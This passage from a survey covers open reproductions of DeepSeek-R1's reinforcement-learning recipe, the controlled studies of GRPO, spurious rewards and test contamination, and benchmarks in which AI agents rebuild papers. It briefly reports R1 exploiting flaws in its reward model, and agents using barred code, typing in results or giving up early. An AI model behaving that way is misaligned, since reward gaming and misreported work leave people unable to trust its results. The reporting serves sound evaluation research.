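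A student model trained on a narrow speciality can apparently outperform its more general teacher there, though someone must still have built the teacher. Hugging Face trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions to programming contest problems and reports that the model beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Huang and colleagues' argument that distillation cannot take a student beyond its teacher therefore holds less strictly than they suggest.

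### Why the reproductions came so quickly

Every group could download a capable base model, whereas EleutherAI and BigScience had spent most of their effort producing one. The survey lists 15 outside projects that used reinforcement learning, and 14 of them started from Qwen2.5 or from one of DeepSeek's distilled models based on it. The exception is MiMo, for which the electronics company Xiaomi trained its own base model.

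This reliance on one family of models makes the evidence narrower than the number of projects suggests. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the Hong Kong group's later study of ten base models, reports that Qwen2.5 could already follow instructions well and check its own work before any reinforcement learning. Some of what looked like newly learned reasoning may have been present from the start. Later experiments with misleading rewards tested this possibility directly.

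Outsiders could also read DeepSeek's earlier paper on GRPO, so nobody had to reconstruct the algorithm from the R1 paper. Its formula sets how strongly training favours or discourages each answer in a group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Several groups therefore selected problems that their model solved only some of the time.

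PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, needs a second network about the same size as the model being trained to predict rewards. GRPO saves that memory by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. But TinyZero, SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero all used PPO successfully. The exact algorithm mattered less than having a good base model and a way to check answers.

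The groups could also use existing software. Pan's team built TinyZero on veRL, a free package for reinforcement learning with language models. Hugging Face combined its own training library with vLLM, which generates text quickly, and with DeepSpeed, the package that EleutherAI and BigScience had used for their much larger models.

Much of the training material came from existing collections of competition problems, which needed a lot of cleaning. Groups removed proof problems, which a simple program cannot grade, and questions that referred to missing diagrams. A checker can reject correct answers because of how they are written. The developers of Bespoke-Stratos found that a rule-based checker kept only 25% of R1's solutions to their mathematics problems, while a language model acting as judge kept 73%. In reinforcement learning, a checker that strict would penalize the model for many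 correct answers.

The groups also used one another's data, which saved time but made their results harder to trust. Light-R1's developers found some MATH-500 test problems in several of the shared training collections, including those of OpenThoughts and Hugging Face. Models trained on those collections may have seen some of the answers.

### What the expanded paper added

The survey appeared about 100 days after R1's release, when outsiders still lacked DeepSeek's training data and most of its settings. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The expanded text, which includes a long supplement, fills many of these gaps.

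Some of the new figures are close to values that outsiders had already reached through ordinary practice. When DeepSeek trained R1 on written examples, it used batches of 128 and a learning rate that started at 0.00005. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reproductions commonly used batches of 96 or 128 and learning rates of 0.00001 or 0.00005.

Outsiders would have had more trouble guessing the clipping limit. After each batch of answers, the algorithm compares every token's new probability with its old one. If the ratio is too far from 1, the token stops contributing to the update. The limit is usually 0.2, so a token can become at most 20% more likely before this happens. DeepSeek used 10 for the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, which allows a token to become 11 times as likely. According to the expanded paper, a lower limit can make the model worse by discarding many tokens'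 contributions, while a higher one can make training unstable.

Two other details concern the schedule of the long runs:

- R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and twice as many after that. Its score and the length of its answers both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. A group that stopped after a few hundred steps, or kept answers short to save money, would never have seen this.
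- The last round of training for R1 itself lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. With more steps, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its rewards rose while its programming got worse.

DeepSeek's reported AIME score for R1-Zero also changed. The survey gives 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first published, while the expanded paper gives 77.9%. Groups that compared their models with R1-Zero in early 2025 were therefore using a lower score than the one DeepSeek reports now.

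### How close the open projects came to R1

Outsiders lacked DeepSeek's scale, as well as the training data and code it still withheld. None of the reinforcement learning reproductions in the survey used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and R1 is about 21 times that size. R1 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the whole model has to fit in memory, so DeepSeek had to spread it over many GPUs and keep copies of its most heavily used parts to balance the load. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, about 44 times as many as the Hong Kong group's 32-billion-parameter run.

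Much of R1's strength came from its base model. When DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting model scored about 31 points lower on the AIME than R1-Zero. Outsiders could download DeepSeek's base model, but few could afford to train it.

The reproductions that came closest to R1 in mathematics combined distillation with reinforcement learning. Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, started with DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and trained it further on about 105,000 mathematics problems and 14,000 programming problems. The preview version of Skywork's model scored 79.7% on the 2024 AIME, against R1's 79.8%. This is a high score for a much smaller model, but the distilled model had already been trained on R1's outputs, and Skywork's further training covered only mathematics and code.

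Two projects from November 2025 reduced the dependence on DeepSeek's weights. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 includes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored within a few points of R1 on the AIME, and the institute released its data, code and weights from pretraining onward. But before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 was trained partly on solutions written by other companies' reasoning models. Prime Intellect, an American company, published the software and problems it used to train INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters and scored higher than R1 on the AIME. INTELLECT-3 started from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai, which has not made that model's training data public.

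## Controlled experiments on the published reasoning recipe

The reproductions of early 2025 showed that outsiders could improve a model's reasoning with a recipe like DeepSeek's. They did not show which parts of the recipe mattered, or how much of the improvement came from the base model. From March 2025, researchers studied both questions by changing one part of the training at a time.

### The GRPO formula

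For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of *G* answers. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

(1 / *G*) × Σᵢ (1 / |*o*ᵢ|) × Σₜ min(*r* × *A*ᵢ, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ) − *β* × KL

The sums run over the answers *i* and over the tokens *t* in each answer.

- *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group.
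- *r* is a token's probability under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.
- The clip function applies the clipping limit *ε* by replacing any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it.
- |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer.
- KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used 0.001 and renewed the reference copy every 400 steps.

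Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is:

√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.433

Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. These are the same values as for 4 correct answers out of 16, because the advantage depends only on the share of correct answers.

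The eight advantages add up to zero, so the two correct answers together gain as much weight as the six wrong ones lose.

*DeepSeek-R1* does not specify whether to divide by 8 or by 7 inside the square root, and both are standard. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a later paper that uses GRPO, has 8 in its formula. Dividing by 7 shrinks every advantage by about 6%, which hardly matters. The division by |*o*ᵢ| turned out to matter more. DeepSeek's earlier paper on GRPO includes it, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a single unit and does not show it.

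### DAPO and the 17-point gap

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, measured how far the published recipe took an experienced team from ByteDance and two universities. They applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. They suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details, and made four changes to the training:

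- **Overlong answers.** The software cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length, and the plain recipe penalised these answers even when the reasoning so far was sound. The team first left them out of training. It then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.
- **A higher upper clipping limit.** The model's answers to a question soon became almost identical, so it rarely tried anything new. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while the limit never restrains a token at 0.9, because 20% more would exceed 1. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one alone.
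- **Equal weight for every token.** The division by |*o*ᵢ| gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. The team weighted all tokens in a group equally.
- **Dynamic sampling.** As the model improved, it answered more and more questions correctly all 16 times and so learned nothing from them. The team discarded these questions, and those the model always got wrong, and drew new ones until the batch was full.

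The overlong change has two parts, so the ablation has five steps:

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36% | 6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

Each row keeps the changes above it, so the gain from a change may depend on its place in the order. The team averaged 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, but chance can still give each score a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. Gains of one or two points could be luck, while those of six and eight are too large for that. Yu and colleagues list one score for each method, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They kept the equal weighting of tokens mainly because it made training more stable.

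The 17-point gap between 30% and 47% is the most direct measure of what the R1 paper left out, though it also reflects the ByteDance team's own choice of problems and settings. The team guessed some settings correctly. It generated 8,192 answers at a time, 16 per question, and split them into 16 batches of 512, exactly as DeepSeek later reported doing for R1-Zero. But DeepSeek's clipping limit of 10 for R1 was far looser than even the raised limit in DAPO, and R1-Zero's answers could be much longer, so DeepSeek may never have run into two of the problems that the ByteDance team had to solve.

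DAPO therefore identifies a set of changes that closes the gap, but DeepSeek may have made different ones. StepFun had matched DeepSeek's score with PPO and different settings, so more than one method can reach it.

The ablation also doesn't measure how much it helped to rewrite the training problems. The team changed its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can check reliably. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked for 11 + 2 + 6.

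### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think longer. It also highlighted an "aha moment", when a partly trained model interrupted its own solution to re-examine it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found other explanations for part of both effects.

The growth in length comes partly from the division by |*o*ᵢ|. In the example above, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. This gives a penalty of about 0.0012 per token if the answer has 500 tokens, and a quarter of that if it has 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

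Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. It triples the raw differences for a question with one correct answer out of eight, but only doubles them for a question with four correct answers.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it was about as accurate as ordinary GRPO, but its wrong answers were much shorter. Its answers still grew longer as its rewards rose, so the bias explains only some of the growth.

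The same bias also affected projects that did not use GRPO. The standard PPO formula does not divide by the length of the answer, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open PPO programs they checked did. These included veRL, on which TinyZero was built, and the code of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The formulas in these projects' reports did not show the problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a later study by SimpleRL's developers, used a corrected formula that weights all tokens equally.

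To investigate the "aha moment", Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions. Even without reinforcement learning, it produced phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning had evidently made an existing behavior more frequent. A small-scale reproduction in which a model begins to write "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a new way to reason.

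Measured gains also depend heavily on the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three templates and averaged its accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Template | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9% | about 40% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | about 40% |
| None | 33.1% | about 40% |

A group using DeepSeek's template could report a gain of 32 points, while a group using no template would find a gain of only seven. Most of the larger gain makes up for points the model lost because the template does not suit it. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make it less like the plain base model DeepSeek used.

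### Spurious rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues tested in *Spurious Rewards* whether the rewards had to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own earlier answers | 27.1 |
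| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: the program gave rewards at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. Correct rewards did clearly better on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model was trained.

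Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other models. Spurious rewards generally helped Qwen models but did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also tested two published methods that train with very little supervision, one of which uses a single example. Both methods worked consistently on Qwen models but usually failed on the others.

One explanation is that the training reinforced a useful behavior the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0%, but the overall score of 49.4% is consistent only with 28.0%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised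 its score by 15 points without training. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the rise in code use to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points rather than 21. Shao and colleagues present code as one example of a habit that training can strengthen, and mention less repetition as another.

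They attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. On average, random advantages should push a token's probability up as often as down. But if a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping limits are 20% above and below that, it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08. If it falls below the lower limit of 0.72, the formula ignores further penalties but still counts rewards, which push it back up. A rare token can cross either limit, so it lacks this one-sided protection. Training therefore tends to preserve what the model already does most.

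To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps, and performance in repeated runs went up or down by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but put clipping at the centre of their explanation in the February 2026 revision.

### Leaked test questions and low starting scores

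Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

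Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. This is strong evidence that many of the older questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the success of spurious rewards. The experiment is better evidence for contamination than against mathematical strength, because long sums are a narrow kind of mathematics, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with them.

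Later studies disagree with parts of both explanations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The researchers believe their training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, because none of that model's published sources include them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account by identifying particular network layers responsible for a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

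A simpler objection concerns the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most gave the untrained model a much lower score than official or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases the trained model was worse than a properly tested untrained one. Measurements of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 illustrate the problem:

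| Model and prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, DeepSeek's R1 template (Liu and colleagues) | 0.0% |
| Untrained, Qwen's default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% |
| Untrained, no template (Liu and colleagues) | 69.0% |
| Trained on random rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 70.8% |
| Trained on correct rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 78.5% |

Training with random rewards brought the model less than two points above the best untrained score, while correct rewards brought it nearly ten points above. The comparison is rough because the groups tested the model differently. Shao's group also found that a prompt of meaningless filler text could raise the untrained model's score. Its follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, puts the improvement at 19.4%, which is close to the gain the group reported from random rewards if the figure means percentage points. Much of the gain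 from random rewards may therefore have come from a change of format.

### Scores that change from run to run

Even a well-chosen prompt does not make a single score reliable. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. They report variation of 5 to 15 percentage points. They call this a standard deviation, but on a test of 30 problems it could hardly exceed 9 points:

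√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

The larger figures therefore probably describe the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring runs. Either way, a model can appear to improve by several problems without having changed. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about three, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least that many for small tests.

Other details of the test also changed the results:

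- The randomness setting, or temperature, shifted scores by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on five different computer clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.
- One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME. The first number in each cell is the score of the starting model and the second is the score after reinforcement learning:

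| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 22.7% | 8.7% → 10.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |

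Liu and colleagues had reported that their model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, solving 13 of 30 problems with a single attempt at each. The retest average corresponds to between eight and nine problems. The gain also disappeared on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that leaked questions could also contribute.

In the retests, reinforcement learning produced clear gains when applied to base models, especially on larger tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR also improved substantially on the 2025 AIME, which had not leaked. However, most of the methods applied to DeepSeek's distilled models produced no meaningful improvement. Distillation was more reliable, and models trained on stronger models' solutions kept their gains on the newer test.

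Contamination is less of a problem for DAPO's ablation than for its final score. DAPO's runs and DeepSeek's all started from the same base model, so any leaked questions were available to every version.

### Which details matter at scale

By late 2025 researchers had proposed many corrections to GRPO, some of them contradictory. Liu and colleagues recommended not dividing by the standard deviation, but *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that this division stabilises training. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested many of the proposals separately and recommends, as a compromise, subtracting the group's average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Combined with equal weighting of tokens, this beat several more complicated recipes. Equal weighting helped base models but did little for models with further training, so results from one kind of model may not apply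 to the other.

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports experiments that removed parts of the GRPO formula. Training became unstable, even in larger models, when raw rewards replaced advantages. It remained stable without clipping and the ratio *r*, and this simplified method beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. A method no better than GRPO would win at least 17 by luck about one time in eight, so the result is better evidence that clipping is unnecessary than that removing it helps. The result is also consistent with DeepSeek's choice of a very loose clipping limit.

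Most of these experiments were much smaller than R1-Zero's training, and a small test can favour the wrong method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) addresses this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It fits each method's results to an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, writes as:

score = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

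Here *r*₀ is the starting score, *C* is the compute spent and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 20% and have a *B* of 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 70% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads 40% to 32.5%. The second overtakes it at 7,000 GPU-hours and leads about 68% to 60% after 100,000. A group that had only enough compute for the short run would choose the method with the lower ceiling.

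The researchers combined existing techniques into a recipe named ScaleRL and trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The curve fitted to the early part of the run closely predicted the final result. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow early progress. Model size mattered most. A large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model. Small experiments can therefore be informative if researchers fit the whole curve instead of comparing scores at the end of a short run.

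### What the controls add to the success stories

A model's score can rise after training because of the reward, the prompt, leaked questions or luck, and a control run can separate some of these effects. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training with correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training with random rewards, so only about a quarter of the gain depended on rewarding the right answers. A group that had trained only with correct rewards could have credited the whole gain to the recipe. The share that depends on correct rewards may be larger on harder or newer tests, where the model could have memorized less.

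Controls also expose failures that look like successes. Yu and colleagues' plain GRPO run raised their base model's AIME score by almost 30 points, from near 0%. On its own, that would have looked like a successful small-scale reproduction. They recognised it as a failure because DeepSeek had published a higher score after training the same base model.

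## Experiments in which AI agents rebuild results from a description

Researchers can use AI agents to test how changes to a description affect a rebuild. These agents are language models that write code, run it and act on the results without human help. An agent can attempt the same task many times, and researchers can change the description between attempts. Nobody can rerun human projects such as Leela Zero or BLOOM with a more detailed paper to see whether the builders would have finished sooner. The agents' tasks are much smaller than those projects, though, and agents may get stuck on different things than engineers do.

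### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves. The team let them search the web but barred them from the authors' code and other people's replications, and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero for breaking this rule.

An author of each paper helped to write its rubric, a tree of requirements that branches into smaller and smaller ones. The 20 rubrics end in 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three kinds:

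- **Code development.** The agent's code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- **Execution.** A particular experiment actually ran.
- **Result match.** The outcome agrees with a result in the paper.

Before grading, the team runs the agent's code on a fresh computer, which makes it easier to spot results that the agent merely typed in. A language model then grades each criterion, and the overall score is a weighted average. If an agent meets half of a branch with weight 3 and all of a branch with weight 1, it gets (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%. When the team compared its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with human graders, the model reached an F1 score, a measure of agreement, of 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.49, and perfect agreement would score 1.

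Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the first tests, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.0%. Most of the models often stopped early, declaring the work finished or impossible. When the team removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%. A low score therefore partly reflects how the agent works, as well as what the paper leaves out.

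For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and allowed them to use AI assistants. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the best of the three continued after the first week. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best human attempts scored 41.4% on average, compared with 26.6% for o1. O1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

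Both the humans and the agents also received clarifications from the papers' authors, much as Leela Chess Zero's developers did from Matthew Lai, so PaperBench doesn't test papers entirely on their own. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 PaperBench requirements, from a slightly larger set of 23 papers, with the text of each paper and found only 45.4% fully specified. For code development, the share was 37.3%. Missing hyperparameters accounted for about a quarter of the gaps. An experienced reader can fill many gaps with standard choices, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what can be rebuilt.

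### PaperBench scores in 2026

Newer models score much higher, but many of their published results come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code by reading it, without running it.

| System | Full PaperBench | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 21.0% | |
| o1, made to use all its time (2025) | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex (2026) | 29.5% | |
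| AiScientist with GLM-5 (2026) | 33.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | | 93.0% |

The 2026 Code-Dev scores come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, which published them in August. They can't be compared with the human score of 41.4%, which depends on running the code. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated across papers, and fitted this line to them:

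full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5%

If the line still held, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full test. This extrapolates far from one old model, but it shows how much a change of test could inflate the newer models' scores.

The full scores for 2026 come from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who gave each agent 24 hours and one GPU per paper. Their own system, AiScientist, divides the work among several agents. One reads the paper, another ranks the tasks, and others write code and run experiments. A coordinator decides what to do next. The agents record their plans, failed runs and diagnoses in shared files, which later agents use to continue the work. Without these files, AiScientist's score dropped by 6.4 points.

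AiScientist's results varied widely between papers, from 8% on one about reinforcement learning to 61% on one about a statistical method. Its average is below the human score of 41.4%, but the human figure covers only three papers, and Chen and colleagues used a different grading model. That model may be stricter, since GLM-5 scored only 22.6% with the simple setup from 2025, barely more than the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had.

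### Pseudocode, text and short papers

PaperBench gives every agent the same kind of description, whereas *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) varies the description and keeps the task the same. The task comes from a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record has a published training program, so the improvements are known exactly.

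In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to reach the speed of the next. Some agents got no further help. Others got pseudocode for the change, a description in ordinary text, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. They scored the agents by the share of the speedup recovered:

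share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9.2 minutes has recovered 40% of the improvement.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The table gives the results with hints, averaged over five ways of organising the agents' search for a solution:

| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Short paper | All three |
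|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini more than twice as much as a short paper did. This fits people's experience with AlphaZero, whose 2018 pseudocode included a limit on random moves that the paper's text left out. The other three models showed no such large advantage from pseudocode, and Claude did better with the short paper. Providing all three descriptions together helped more consistently and produced the best single result, 46% for o3-mini with one of the search methods. These results don't isolate the effect of format, because pseudocode written from a finished program may also include details that a summary omits.

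Giving the models more information sometimes worsened their results. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool released so recently that the models may not have known about it. When the researchers added an article explaining the tool, with examples, the share of the speedup that o3-mini reproduced fell from 10% to 6%. R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

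Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of on the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and nothing by the third. Someone rebuilding a large system faces this harder version of the task, because they have no correct program to return to after each step.

These models date from early 2025, and current ones write code far more reliably, so the percentages are out of date and the ranking of the descriptions may be too.

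### Released code and records of failure

The speedrunning agents always started from a working program. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, studied how agents' success depends on what authors release. They chose one target number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, taking it from the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. An agent succeeded if it got close enough to that number in an experiment it ran itself. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the logs and outputs of every run, because an agent's own report is not good evidence.

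| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | 4 | 15% |

The difference between 14 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 9 and 4 could be. The comparison isn't a true experiment, because each row contains different papers, and authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or do work that is easier to repeat.

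Released code was far from sufficient. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning authors' code, but that test included only papers whose code was known to work. In *RECLAIM* the agents had to work with whatever the authors had released. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The four agents did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the success rates are probably well below what was possible in 2026.

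Humans have done much better without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort from 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) this way, though those papers were older and the standard of success was different.

Liu and colleagues tested a package meant to replace the usual paper and code. It contains the claims in a structured form, code with every setting explained, raw results, and a record of failed experiments. With the package, agents answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4% with the paper and its code repository. Their success rate at reproducing results rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%.

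The record of failures is the closest parallel to the OPT and BLOOM diaries. On five open-ended research tasks, the record helped agents progress faster, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything that earlier runs had not explored.

### A larger reproduction

According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026), Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a paper on choosing data to train reasoning models, but no starting code. Over about five days, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 GPU training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results.

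The agent then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME. That is less than one problem, so the improvement could easily be luck. The reproduction is stronger evidence, because it shows that an agent can now take a project of this kind from a paper to finished results. But Alibaba chose the example to present its model, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

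### Leaked solutions and missing scale

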